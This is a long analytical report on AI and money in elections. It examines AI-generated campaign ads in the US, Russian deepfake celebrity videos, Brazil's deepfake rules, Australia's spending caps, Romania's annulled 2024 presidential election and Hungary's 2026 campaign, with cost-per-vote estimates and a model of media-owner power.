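Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, acknowledged in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the count misses less obvious uses of AI. Better detection may explain some of the count's rise from 33 ads and about $20 million in May to 164 ads and just under $80 million in early September. Even so, $137 million is only about 1.2 per cent of the $11.6 billion in total political advertising projected in AdImpact's *Republicans Hold Aired Spend Advantage in Senate Battlegrounds*.

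Republicans paid for 81 per cent of the AI ads and accounted for 88 per cent of the spending on them. Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to accept AI ads because their leaders had praised the technology. But in a survey that Greenwood cites, 95 per cent of likely voters thought it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

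The AI industry also spends money on elections to influence who regulates AI, and the ads it funds don't have to be made with AI. By mid-July, super PACs focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to WYSU (2026). Xinhua reports that one of them, Leading the Future, spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

Neither the count nor a perfect estimate of what $137 million of advertising achieves can show how many votes the AI ads changed, because without AI the same groups would presumably have spent most of the money on ordinary ads. The effect of AI is only the difference between the campaign with AI and the one without it. That difference depends on whether the AI ads were more persuasive and on what the advertisers did with the money they saved on production. Nobody has measured either. Brumfiel (2026), in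 *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, reported in September that it was unclear whether the ads would turn out voters.

### The fake celebrities

From early September, AI-generated videos on X showed Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities urging Americans not to vote for Democrats. The videos carried the logos of real news outlets. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian accounts, attributed them to Matryoshka, a Russian bot network, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Mark Warner and Jim Himes, senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said a classified American intelligence report also described a Russian campaign using AI. A second Russian network spread fake videos about Talarico.

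There is fairly strong evidence that somebody attempted this, but much weaker evidence that voters saw it. Some clips reached 200,000 views within an hour and then stopped gaining views, and the posts drew almost no likes or reposts. Meduza cites Bloomberg's finding that fake engagement had inflated the numbers. There is no evidence about the effect on votes, but a network that has to fake its audience probably isn't changing many.

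Federal law already forbids foreign nationals to spend any money on American campaigns, so a lower spending cap would not restrict Russia further. The ban is hard to enforce because a bot network posts its videos for free and leaves no invoice with a television station. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook engineer quoted by Xinhua, says that for very little money such an operation can now achieve a quality that was impossible in 2016. If she is right, tracing spending will become a less effective way to find these operations.

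Stopping such a campaign depends on people who can recognise it and warn others. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners before the midterms.

### Public money and fast removal in Brazil

Brazil elected a president, Congress and state governors in October 2026 under very different campaign funding rules. Its Supreme Court banned company donations in 2015, and Congress later created a public campaign fund to replace them. The fund held nearly 5 billion reais in both 2022 and 2024, and parties receive most of it according to their strength in Congress. Individuals may donate up to 10 per cent of their previous year's income.

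Brazil also limits campaign spending for every office. In 2022 a presidential candidate could spend about 89 million reais in the first round, plus half that amount in a runoff. Brazil has no legal equivalent of the super PAC. Candidates can't buy television time, but parties receive free slots, mostly according to their size. Campaigns may pay to promote their own candidate online but not to attack an opponent. Most of the AI attack ads in Texas would therefore have been illegal in Brazil even if they had used only real images.

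The Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazilian elections, added rules on AI in February 2024. It banned deepfakes intended to help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown has agreed. Campaigns must label other AI-generated material, and they can't use a chatbot to impersonate the candidate. A candidate who breaks the deepfake ban can lose their place on the ballot or, if elected, their office. This penalty deters a wealthy campaign far more than a fine would, but it doesn't deter people running anonymous accounts from abroad.

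The court can also order fast removal. Under a 2022 rule on false claims about the electoral process, a platform has two hours to obey an order, or one hour from two days before the vote until three days after it. The platform is fined 100,000 to 150,000 reais for each further hour it takes. The court's president can extend an order to identical copies of the post without a new case. The Buenos Aires order against the fake Macri video, by contrast, covered only nine accounts, so other accounts could still have reposted the video.

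These are deadlines and not measurements, and as in Buenos Aires, they begin only when the platform receives the order.

Critics object that Brazil's electoral court has too much power because it writes the rules, enforces them and judges the disputes. Its 2022 rule covers claims "seriously" out of context as well as false ones, and campaigns often disagree about context. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, but three of the electoral court's seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court, so its ruling is less reassuring than an independent review would be.

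The defence is that a normal appeal would end long after the election. That argument works for a wrong election date or a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn, but much less well for an insulting cartoon or an exaggerated attack, which voters are supposed to judge for themselves.

### Australia's new caps

In February 2025 the Australian parliament passed a law capping political donations and spending. A donor may give up to A$50,000 a year to a candidate or party. A candidate may spend up to A$800,000 in one House seat, a party up to A$90 million nationally, and a large outside group up to A$11.25 million. The law was originally set to start in July 2026, so the caps did not apply to the May 2025 election. The next general election, due by 2028, should be the first under them.

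The limits treat parties and independents differently. A party's general advertising, which doesn't name a local candidate or seat, counts towards the A$90 million national limit but not the A$800,000 limit for each seat. If a party spent A$30 million on such advertising in 30 close seats, voters in each seat would receive an average of A$1 million of it on top of the local campaign. An independent has no national campaign and must stop at A$800,000. Independents have criticised the law for this. AI makes the difference slightly more important, because a party can now adapt its general message to each audience very cheaply.

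### What a cap limits when AI cuts costs

An ad campaign has to pay to make its messages and pay to deliver them:

people reached = (budget − production cost) ÷ delivery cost per person

Suppose a candidate spends the full A$800,000 in an Australian seat with about 120,000 voters. Production costs A$80,000, and showing one voter the ads repeatedly costs A$8, so the campaign reaches 90,000 people. If AI cuts production costs to A$8,000, the campaign reaches 99,000. A 90 per cent fall in the cost of making ads increases reach by only 10 per cent because production was only a tenth of the budget.

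Even this gain may not last, because television has a fixed number of slots during a campaign. If all the parties spend their savings on more airtime, they will mostly raise its price. *GOP's war for eyeballs* (Nichols and Kight, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Republicans in the North Carolina Senate race were spending more than Democrats but getting fewer ad views.

For conversations, by contrast, most of the cost is the human caller's time. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) quotes a Republican operative who expects AI agents to phone voters and try to persuade them. Suppose a completed call costs A$5 with a human caller and A$1.10 with AI, and one voter in ten is willing to talk.

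| | Human callers | AI callers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that A$60,000 could pay for | 12,000 | about 54,500 |
| Voters willing to talk | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Cost of talking to all of them | A$60,000 | A$13,200 |
| Votes gained at 2 per 100 conversations | 240 | 240 |
| Cost per vote | A$250 | A$55 |

The cost per vote falls by more than three-quarters, but the campaign gains no extra votes from its calls because it has run out of people to call. It can spend the remaining A$46,800 on ads for another 5,850 people. These figures are invented, and voters may be less willing to talk to a machine than to a neighbour. The example also assumes that machine and human calls have the same effect per conversation, and that effect is generous even for human callers, because late canvassing achieves so little in general elections.

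In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on automated calls, which generally requires the recipient's consent. A campaign therefore can't legally use AI voices to call every mobile number in a district.

Spending caps usually don't count volunteers' unpaid time. A popular candidate with a thousand volunteers has therefore always had an advantage that a rich one couldn't easily buy under a cap, but cheap AI callers reduce that advantage.

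### What a persuaded voter costs

Published estimates of the cost of a vote vary enormously, partly because they count different things.

| Method | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (Chen and colleagues) | One persuaded voter | $48 to $74 |
| Conventional campaigning (Chen and colleagues) | One persuaded voter | About $100 |
| Facebook and Instagram ads in 2020 (Cato Institute) | One net vote | At least $33 |
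| Television ads (earlier estimate cited by the Cato Institute) | One net vote | About $167 |
| Online ads over eight months (from Aggarwal's results) | One vote on the margin, through turnout only | Roughly $1,500 |

Chen and colleagues based their estimate on opinions people gave in a survey. If the effect on votes faded as much over five weeks as the effect on those opinions did, a vote on polling day would cost between $84 and $130. The chatbot's advantage over conventional campaigning would then depend on how fast the conventional effect fades. The estimate also can't hold at every scale, because a campaign starts with the people who are easiest to recruit and each further conversation will cost more.

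The Facebook figure is a minimum, and the real price could be many times higher.

The $1,500 figure is a rough estimate. The $8.9 million campaign against Trump in Aggarwal's study raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. If the 1.7 million people who saw the ads were evenly split between the two groups, the campaign shifted the margin by about 5,950 votes, at a cost of roughly $1,500 each. The turnout effects are barely distinguishable from zero, and the calculation leaves out anyone who changed sides, so the true cost could be far higher or lower.

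That experiment provides more reliable evidence on the cost of delivering ads. It cost about $5.20 to show each person 754 ads, or about $7 per thousand. Showing people ads is already cheap, so the main expense is finding people whose votes the ads will change. So far, AI has done less to solve that problem than to lower the other costs of advertising.

### When a cap favours the other side

A spending cap still restricts a campaign that has to pay domestic companies to reach its audience, since those companies keep records and AI hasn't reduced their prices. The cap has much less effect when people share the campaign's message for free.

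Suppose a spending cap lets two candidates buy one million ad views each, and an influencer with a large following gives one of them another million for free. The cap is meant to stop rich candidates from drowning out poor ones, but here it bars the other candidate from buying a second million views to catch up. The free audience might belong to a celebrity, a newspaper owner or the owner of a social network, and AI lets any of them produce a steady supply of material for it.

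The influencer may also be receiving undeclared money, as investigators alleged in Romania's annulled presidential election. A similar problem arose in the 2024 race for mayor of São Paulo, where in August a judge suspended the social media accounts of Pablo Marçal, a candidate with a huge online following, over allegations that Marçal had paid followers to spread clips of him. A paid follower's clip looks the same to viewers as an enthusiast's. Marçal finished third, less than one percentage point short of a place in the runoff, and it is not obvious from the result what effect the clips or the suspension had.

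A regulator could count paid influencers' posts as advertising and require platforms to report payments. This would help with domestic campaigns but do little about payments in cash or cryptocurrency. Supporters who really are unpaid should still be able to post.

### Does unlimited money buy votes?

Talarico won in Texas although his side accounted for only 27 per cent of the ad spending in the two weeks to 11 October. At the television price of $167 per net vote, the gap of about $44 million would have been worth roughly 265,000 votes to Paxton. Talarico might have won by that many more votes if the spending had been equal. Or the estimate may fail at this scale, because voters who have already seen the same attack 40 times learn nothing from seeing it again.

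The result of one race can't distinguish between these possibilities. Comparing many races is also difficult, because groups spend where they expect a close contest, and sometimes where their candidate is in trouble. Boak took the $10 million purchase in September as a sign that a once-safe Republican seat had become competitive. Heavy spending can therefore be correlated with losing even if every ad gains votes.

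Experiments avoid that problem, and most of them put the effect of a general-election campaign close to zero. But they mainly compare a little more advertising with a little less in races where both sides are already well funded, so they don't show what would happen if one side had $70 million and the other had nothing. In a primary or a race for county judge, where the opponent may be unable to afford a reply, an outside group could do much more with $1 million than in a Senate race. A cheap AI ad also makes the largest difference to what a campaign can afford in these smaller contests, because production takes up more of a small budget. If a local candidate has $10,000 and a professional video costs $5,000, AI can nearly double the money left for showing the video to voters.

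## Romania's annulled presidential election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. He had entered the race in October, campaigned almost entirely online, and reported spending nothing on his campaign. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

Romania elects its president in two rounds, as France does. In the first round, six candidates won more than 6 per cent each, and several others shared the remaining tenth of the vote.

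| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu | Independent | 2,120,401 | 22.94% |
| Elena Lasconi | USR (pro-European) | 1,772,500 | 19.18% |
| Marcel Ciolacu | Social Democrats | 1,769,760 | 19.15% |
| George Simion | AUR (nationalist) | 1,281,325 | 13.86% |
| Nicolae Ciucă | National Liberals | 811,952 | 8.79% |
| Mircea Geoană | Independent | 583,898 | 6.32% |

### A gap of 2,740 votes

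Lasconi beat Ciolacu for a place in the runoff by 2,740 votes out of 9.2 million. If 1,371 of her voters had chosen him instead, he would have faced Georgescu. The two-candidate runoff of May 2025 was decided by 829,589 votes, so changing the winner would have required 414,795 voters to switch, about 300 times as many.

A two-candidate race has only one vote gap, which is usually large in a national election. A crowded first round adds the gap between second and third place, which can also decide who becomes president.

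If candidate A would beat B in a runoff but lose to C, and B and C are nearly tied for second, an operation to help A only has to lift B above C. It doesn't need to change anyone's opinion of A. Attacks on the elimination order in a ranked count work similarly.

The attacker has to predict which candidates will finish second and third. One poll from 20–22 November put Ciolacu first, Lasconi second and Simion third, less than a percentage point behind her. Georgescu was fifth, with 8.1 per cent. An attacker who relied on that poll would have targeted the gap between Lasconi and Simion, which turned out to be 491,175 votes.

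Georgescu's place in the runoff was much safer. He would have missed it if about 351,000 of his voters, or one in six, had stayed at home or chosen minor candidates, or if about 233,000 had split almost evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu.

The online campaign for Georgescu could have changed who he faced in the runoff, even if he would have qualified without it. For example, if the campaign took 11,371 votes from Ciolacu and 8,629 from Lasconi, Ciolacu would have finished second without it, instead of Lasconi. Nobody knows how many votes it actually took from each, and its organisers couldn't have known either.

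### Georgescu's rise on TikTok

VIGINUM, the French government agency that looks for foreign digital interference, wrote the fullest public account of the online campaign, *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025). TikTok had almost 9 million users in Romania, a country of 19 million people. Georgescu's TikTok followers and views tripled between 10 and 24 November, and videos with his name as a hashtag drew 73.2 million views in one week.

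That is about eight views for every Romanian user, but it doesn't show how many voters saw the videos. A hashtag can also appear on videos that attack the candidate.

It isn't clear how much of his support appeared in those two weeks. VIGINUM cites polls that gave him less than 1 per cent four weeks before the vote and 10.6 per cent on 20–21 November. The president's office puts him at 3 per cent two weeks before the vote. He then won almost 23 per cent. Either half of his voters made up their minds in the last few days or the polls missed many of them. If the polls missed them, the late burst of TikTok activity explains less of his success.

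### What the intelligence notes alleged

On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes that the security services and the interior ministry had prepared for the national defence council. According to VIGINUM's summary, the domestic intelligence service alleged that almost 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 and had done little until 11 November. The accounts used separate internet addresses, which made them hard to link to each other. Groups on Telegram and Discord gave members videos to post and told them where to comment.

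These claims came from intelligence agencies, and VIGINUM's report doesn't independently confirm them because it relies heavily on the same notes. TikTok's disclosures are better evidence that somebody ran fake accounts. The company said it found a network of 27,199 fake accounts, which posted more comments than videos. But the network mainly promoted AUR, the party of Georgescu's rival Simion, and promoted Georgescu only "to a lesser extent". The two totals are close, but they don't necessarily describe the same accounts.

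Many of the other accounts may have belonged to real people. TikTok told the Romanian authorities that "coordinated volunteers" were involved, and VSquare, an investigative news site, also describes a network of activists using their own accounts. Ordinary campaigns encourage volunteers to post the same message, which is different from pretending to be thousands of people or hiding a payment.

Fake comments can increase a TikTok account's reach. The Romanian news outlet Recorder tested this by using several thousand fake accounts to give a TikTok account a million views and thousands of comments, and TikTok soon recommended the account to real users. The test didn't measure whether this exposure changed anyone's vote, and VIGINUM itself says that overexposure is not enough to explain a vote.

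### Who paid the influencers?

More than a hundred influencers, with over 8 million followers between them, took part in one paid campaign, apparently without knowing whom it would help. They received a script through FameUp, a Romanian marketing platform, for videos that encouraged voting and described an ideal candidate without naming anyone. Other accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. Most of the videos were not labelled as paid.

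The interior ministry gave a rate of about €78 for an influencer with 20,000 followers. At that rate, hiring influencers with a combined 8 million followers would cost roughly €31,000, a tiny sum for a national campaign. The number of people reached may be lower, because the same person may follow several influencers.

FameUp named two organisations as its clients, but VIGINUM found no trace of either online. Romanian reporting has since linked some of the promotion to National Liberal money. *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate* (Neag and Cristea, 2026) describes an open criminal case into whether funds meant for Ciucă paid for advertising for Georgescu. If prosecutors confirm this, one of Georgescu's opponents helped to pay for his publicity. A script that names no candidate would make this possible, because whoever controls the comments can supply the name.

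A second source of money was Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian who sent at least $381,000 in TikTok gifts to influencers who supported Georgescu. Viewers buy these gifts to send during live broadcasts. VSquare reports that prosecutors accused Peșchir of 265 counts of voter bribery, totalling $879,000. He says he simply enjoys tipping people with money he earned, according to an account published by ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site.

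The intelligence service also reported that a supposedly South African agency had offered influencers €1,000 for a video. Journalists at *Le Monde* traced the agency to a Polish marketing firm, and VIGINUM found technical links between that firm and an advertising company in Kyiv, whose director had publicly supported Ukraine against Russia. The client could still have been Russian, but these links don't show that. In February 2025 VIGINUM still considered the campaign's sponsor unknown.

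The evidence about Russia's role remains disputed. Iohannis admitted that he lacked enough direct evidence to name Russia, as Ernst reported in *Romanian president says elections were annulled*. His successor, Nicușor Dan, said in September 2025 that prosecutors had found proof of Russian interference, including the use of Russian firms for advertising, according to Brăteanu in *President Nicușor Dan stated that the evidence of Russian interference*. Even if he is right, the evidence shows an attempt to influence the election but not how many votes changed.

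Georgescu denied using troll farms and credited his popularity to volunteers. Prosecutors charged him with six offences in February 2025, but according to VSquare none of them concerned the TikTok campaign.

TikTok denied favouring his account over those of other candidates, and argued that whoever posts political material is responsible for labelling it. On 17 December 2024 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against the company under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It cited "serious indications" of foreign interference, according to *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025), and set out to examine TikTok's advertising policies and recommendation systems. Opening proceedings does not establish that TikTok broke the law.

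### How much of this was AI?

The public evidence points to very little use of AI in the Romanian campaign. *Romania* (2024), from the Polish research institute OSW, quotes the court's complaint that Georgescu had used "artificial intelligence" as well as digital technologies that broke election law. But VIGINUM describes no AI-generated material in the campaign, and its one example of such material concerns content farms that publish in English and French.

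The court may have had in mind TikTok's recommendation system, which is a form of AI, but in that sense every candidate on TikTok uses AI.

The methods that VIGINUM documents predate generative AI. Volunteers edited ready-made clips by hand so that TikTok would treat them as original, and people followed instructions on which comments to post. A generative model could do much of that work today. A campaign using one would still need accounts to post from and influencers with an audience, which is where most of the known money went.

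### Why the court annulled the election

The court had confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. The notes became public two days later, and on 6 December all nine judges agreed to annul the election. They acted on their own initiative, under an article of the constitution that makes the court responsible for the conduct of presidential elections. Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the runoff.

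Rachieru (2026), in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*, gives the president's office's summary of the three grounds:

- Hidden funding and opaque use of digital technology, including social media algorithms, gave one candidate a large advantage in exposure online.
- Advertising without the labels that the law requires added to this advantage.
- The same candidate declared no spending despite heavy publicity.

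The court did not formally rely on Russian interference, though many people believe that it was the reason for the annulment. International IDEA writes that the court found Russian actors had meddled. Dan said the opposite in November 2026, as Nitu reported in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (2026), and then clarified within hours that Russia had still tried to manipulate the election. For two years, supporters of the annulment have often cited Russian interference to defend it.

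The third ground was that somebody had paid for publicity while Georgescu's accounts showed no spending. But the known payments went to influencers, not to Georgescu, so the court needed to show that they belonged in his accounts, either because he knew about them or because the law counts such help as campaign spending.

### Objections to the annulment

Critics first questioned the timing. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) asks what could have justified such a reversal in four days. The new material consisted largely of the notes. The president's office now concedes that the evidence was "incomplete at the time of the ruling", but says later checks have confirmed the signs of wrongdoing the court relied on. Even if they have, a court has to justify a decision with what it knows when it decides.

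The objection about votes is harder to answer. The president's office says the court had no need to measure the campaign's effect, and that the effect is obvious because Georgescu went from 3 per cent to 23 per cent in two weeks. But the rise may have had other causes. Voters may have wanted an outsider, and Ciolacu belonged to a governing party. At least one poll also had Georgescu well above 3 per cent before election day.

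The annulment also cancelled millions of votes for candidates accused of no wrongdoing. Lasconi, who lost her place in the runoff, condemned the decision (Mocanu, 2026, *Elena Lasconi, la doi ani de la primul tur al prezidențialelor anulate*). Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called it a black stain on the court's history in an interview (Novacovici and Hera, 2026, *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*).

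Defenders of the annulment can reply that the alternatives were also bad. If the court had removed only Georgescu, it would have had to decide whether to give his place to Ciolacu, who was then prime minister. If it had let the runoff go ahead, Georgescu might have taken office before anyone finished investigating. Polls gave no clear indication of who would win the runoff, ranging from a two-point lead for Lasconi to a 26-point lead for Georgescu.

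### The rerun of May 2025

Election officials barred Georgescu from the new election. Simion won the first round on 4 May with almost twice as many votes as Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, but Dan won the runoff two weeks later by 53.6 to 46.4 per cent. Turnout in the runoff was 64.7 per cent, compared with 52.6 per cent in the annulled round.

Simion's 5.3 million votes suggest that the 2024 TikTok campaign did not create the demand for a nationalist outsider by itself. Some people probably voted for Simion in protest at the annulment, so his total doesn't show how Georgescu would have done without the campaign.

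Suspicious accounts appeared again, and Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* describes 323 on TikTok that impersonated candidates or parties during five weeks of monitoring.

After losing, Simion asked the court to annul this election too, "for exactly the same reasons" as in December. bne IntelliNews' *Romania’s Constitutional Court rejects request to annul presidential election* reports his claims that Moldova had spent €100 million to influence voters and that French intelligence had pressed Telegram's founder to restrict conservative campaigns. Moldova's government denied the accusation. The court unanimously rejected his request, and independent observers said the election had been well organised, according to DW.

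### How suspicion becomes an attack on the result

An annulment gives any candidate who loses a later election a precedent for seeking to void it. Simion could use the court's earlier reasoning by alleging foreign interference. Such claims are easy to make and take a long time to disprove.

The annulment also gave the other side a grievance. A report by AUR (2025) treats it as a coup and claims that the authorities cancelled the vote because they disliked the winner. The party can make this argument without deepfakes because the court did cancel an election that its opponent was leading. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) notes that after two years there is still no comprehensive official explanation, and that each camp has found its own arguments. According to Elbers's *2024* (2026), Dan may not publish a separate report.

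Georgescu, the former mercenary Horațiu Potra and 20 others went on trial in September 2026. Prosecutors accuse them of acting against the constitutional order. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) describes an alleged plan to make protests against the annulment violent. The court has not yet decided whether the plan existed.

A foreign attacker can therefore do damage without persuading anyone, if investigators discover the operation and a court overreacts. A clumsy operation is easier to discover. VIGINUM counts the loss of trust in the election among the campaign's main harms. Anghel (2024) warned in *Why Romania Just Canceled Its Presidential Election* that the court's sudden reversal could itself weaken faith in democracy.

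### What an annulment should have to prove

In January 2025, the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional experts at the Council of Europe, published general standards for annulling elections but did not rule on Romania's case. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) says that courts should annul an election only as a last resort, when irregularities may have affected the outcome, and shouldn't rely on classified intelligence alone. Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* argues that the Romanian ruling breached most of the commission's principles.

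Asking whether an irregularity "may have affected the outcome" is a weak test in a crowded first round. In Romania, an irregularity that moved one voter in 6,700 from Lasconi to Ciolacu would have changed who reached the runoff, and every national campaign probably has an irregularity that large. But a court can't demand proof that particular votes changed, because the ballot is secret.

A better test would compare the unlawful part of a campaign with the margin that decided the result for the candidate it helped. Georgescu's first-round lead over third place was about 351,000 votes, or 3.8 per cent of all votes cast. If hidden advertising and fake accounts reached half of all voters, they would have had to win him 7.6 extra votes per 100 people reached to produce that lead. If they reached a quarter, they would have had to win him 15.2.

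These are large effects, bigger than the gains from an eight-minute chatbot conversation in the Canadian election experiment. They aren't impossible for a candidate most voters had never heard of, because people are easier to persuade about someone unfamiliar. A court could ask TikTok how many adults in Romania had seen the unlabelled videos, and ask pollsters when Georgescu's supporters had first noticed him. The answers would give only a range. If even the top of the range fell well short of 351,000, annulment would be hard to justify, and punishing whoever broke the law would be enough.

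The judges would also have had to let the candidates see and challenge the evidence. That would have taken weeks, and the runoff was two days away. However, the same ruling kept Iohannis in office until a new president took the oath, so Romania would still have had a president while the court examined the evidence. If the law had allowed the judges to postpone the runoff, they could have investigated before deciding whether to annul the election.

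## Hungary's 2026 election and concentrated media ownership

Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed Hungary since 2010, and the state and the party's allies controlled much of the news. This advantage was visible, whereas the people who promoted Călin Georgescu hid who was paying. Fidesz's 2026 campaign also relied heavily on AI-generated video. On 12 April the party lost by a wide margin to Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar.

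### Who controlled the news

The largest pro-government media group was KESMA, a foundation that brought together several hundred newspapers, websites and broadcasters. Owners friendly to the government had donated most of them in 2018, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. The public broadcaster and TV2, a private channel outside KESMA, also favoured the government.

ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports on six television channels that election observers monitored from 9 March. The table gives the share of political airtime on the three with the clearest bias.

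| | Government | Fidesz | Tisza |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (public) | 43% | 22% | 29% |
| TV2 (private) | 51% | 21% | 26% |
| Hír TV (KESMA) | 20% | 60% | 18% |

All three channels covered the government and Fidesz mostly in neutral or positive terms and Tisza mostly in negative ones, so Tisza's share of airtime on M1 makes the coverage look more balanced than it was. Airtime also doesn't measure how many people were watching.

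State advertising gave the governing party a second way to reach the same viewers. The state energy company put up billboards that read "Energy. Security", which echoed a Fidesz theme, and TV2 often ran government spots alongside its news and entertainment. These spots delivered a message and also brought the channel revenue. Parliament had abolished the limit on campaign spending in June 2025, but a limit on party spending would not have covered this advertising anyway, because the state paid for it.

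Penalties for biased coverage were tiny. The highest fine the election commission imposed on public media was less than 2 million forints (about €5,200), and the supreme court cut it to a sixth of that amount.

Independent journalism still had a national audience. ODIHR found balanced coverage on two private television channels, RTL and ATV, and neutral to critical coverage on news sites such as Telex, 24.hu and hvg.hu. Tisza had toured the country since mid-2025, and both parties used Facebook, by far the most popular platform. Meta and Google had stopped selling political ads in the EU by October 2025, so the parties depended mainly on posts that people chose to share. Fourteen Fidesz candidates got around the ban, running 181 Facebook ads in the first 25 days of January. Facebook later classed 19 of the ads as political and removed them.

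Hungarians could therefore hear both sides, but they usually had to follow several outlets to do so. Someone who relied on M1 alone would have heard plenty about Tisza but very little in its favour.

### The AI videos

*The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), by EDMO, a European network that monitors disinformation, calls generative AI the campaign's most striking novelty. The best-known example is a 33-second video. Fidesz's Budapest branch posted it on Facebook on 18 February, according to Eurochild's *AI war video in Hungary’s campaign sparks child rights concerns* (2026). A little girl waits for her father to come home, and the film cuts to a battlefield where he kneels blindfolded in a Hungarian uniform and is shot. The narrator gives the election date and calls Fidesz "the safe choice".

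The video supported Orbán's claim that Tisza would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. Magyar protested the next day. Reuters reported that Tisza's position was that it would send neither weapons nor troops. Children's rights groups objected that the video could frighten children. Orbán's chief of staff, Gergely Gulyás, defended it as a picture of what war is really like, according to RBC-Ukraine.

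A Facebook page called "Not our war" ran similar videos, with the same waiting child and shooting. *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* (2026), by the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, reports that most of the page's material came out before the Fidesz video. EDMO adds that small pages with unclear owners aimed such videos at voters in the district where the justice minister was standing. This targeting suggests that whoever was responsible considered where votes count.

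In another video, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, phones Magyar late at night and speaks in Hungarian. ODIHR found it on Orbán's official account, while EDMO attributes it to the National Resistance Movement, a group allied with Fidesz whose AI videos drew millions of views. Hungary has about 8.1 million registered voters, but as with the Talarico ads, the view count doesn't show how many of those voters watched.

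Gulyás had combined AI-generated video with footage from a friendly television channel in 2025. Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025) describes a clip on his Facebook page in which a Hír TV presenter says he thinks Magyar has lost his mind, followed by an AI-generated Magyar raging at a computer. The words "AI-generated video" appeared on the screen.

Fidesz and Orbán labeled the most prominent fakes, the execution scene and the von der Leyen call, as AI in their posts. A law that only requires disclosure, like those in most American states with deepfake rules, would have allowed both. Few viewers can have needed a label to know that the execution scene wasn't real footage. The disputed claim was about what Tisza would do in office, and a label doesn't address that.

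Tisza's side also made doubtful claims. Magyar accused Fidesz of wanting to bring back conscription, but a fact-check published by EDMO found no such initiative. He was probably relying on something Orbán had said 25 years earlier.

Covert accounts seem to have mattered much less than official ones. TikTok removed a Hungarian network of 107 accounts that attacked Tisza and had 37,070 followers. It also removed a Ukraine-based network of 45 accounts that attacked Orbán and other European politicians and had 47,114 followers. Both followings were small, and some of the followers may have been fake or foreign.

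### What the defeat shows

Tisza won 53.2 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). Fidesz won 38.6 per cent and 52 seats. Turnout was a record 79.56 per cent, and Orbán conceded within hours.

The gap of 14.6 percentage points is roughly 900,000 votes, so Fidesz would have needed about 450,000 Tisza voters to switch to tie the national vote. Hungary elects 106 members by plurality in single-member districts and the rest from national lists, which gives the leading party extra seats. This system turned Fidesz's lead into a two-thirds majority in 2022 and did the same for Tisza in 2026. A media advantage therefore helps a party much more when it is narrowly ahead than when it has fallen well behind.

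The result shows that friendly media and AI videos cannot always save a government, though Fidesz might have lost by more without them. February polls, taken before most voters had seen the execution video, put Tisza 8 to 12 points ahead, and its lead on polling day was, if anything, larger. But polls can miss by as much as that difference, and many other things happen in the last two months of a campaign.

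After 16 years, most Hungarians also had their own experience of Orbán's government, including its hospitals and prices. They could check a television claim that prices were under control against what they paid in shops. Tisza was newer and less familiar, and persuasion experiments suggest that attacks on it should have been more effective than praise for Orbán, but nobody has separated the effects of the two.

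### How much power an owner could have

In *Media Power*, the economist Andrea Prat (2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would if reporting were unbiased. This power is very hard to measure directly, so Prat calculates an upper limit.

The calculation starts with attention share, which is based on a survey of where people get political news. Someone who names only M1 is counted as giving it all of their attention, while someone who names M1, RTL, Telex and Facebook gives each a quarter. A source's attention share is the average over all voters, and an owner's share is the total for everything it owns. News Corp's 2012 figure, for example, combined Fox with *The Wall Street Journal*, according to a World Economic Forum explanation of the method. Older measures of concentration typically treat television and newspapers as separate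 markets, so they don't show how much of a person's news comes from the same owner across both.

The upper limit then follows from a simple model. Suppose a share *s* of voters would choose candidate A if all reporting were honest. Each voter decides on the strength of one news item, which comes from her various sources in proportion to the attention she gives them. An owner with attention share *a* makes every one of its items favour candidate B, and everybody believes what they see. A keeps *s*(1 − *a*) of the votes, and loses if

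*s*(1 − *a*) < ½

With honest reporting, A's lead would have been 2*s* − 1. Rearranging gives the largest lead that the owner could overturn:

largest lead = *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

The swing, the share of voters who change sides, is half of that lead. An owner with half of all attention could overturn any lead.

Real voters don't believe everything. If only a share *n* are naive, and the rest see through the bias and vote as they would have anyway, *a* becomes *n* × *a*. According to figures from Columbia Business School, at least one organisation in each of 36 countries had an attention share of 8 per cent or more. If a quarter of voters are naive, such an organisation could swing 1 per cent of the vote, enough to overturn a lead of 2 points.

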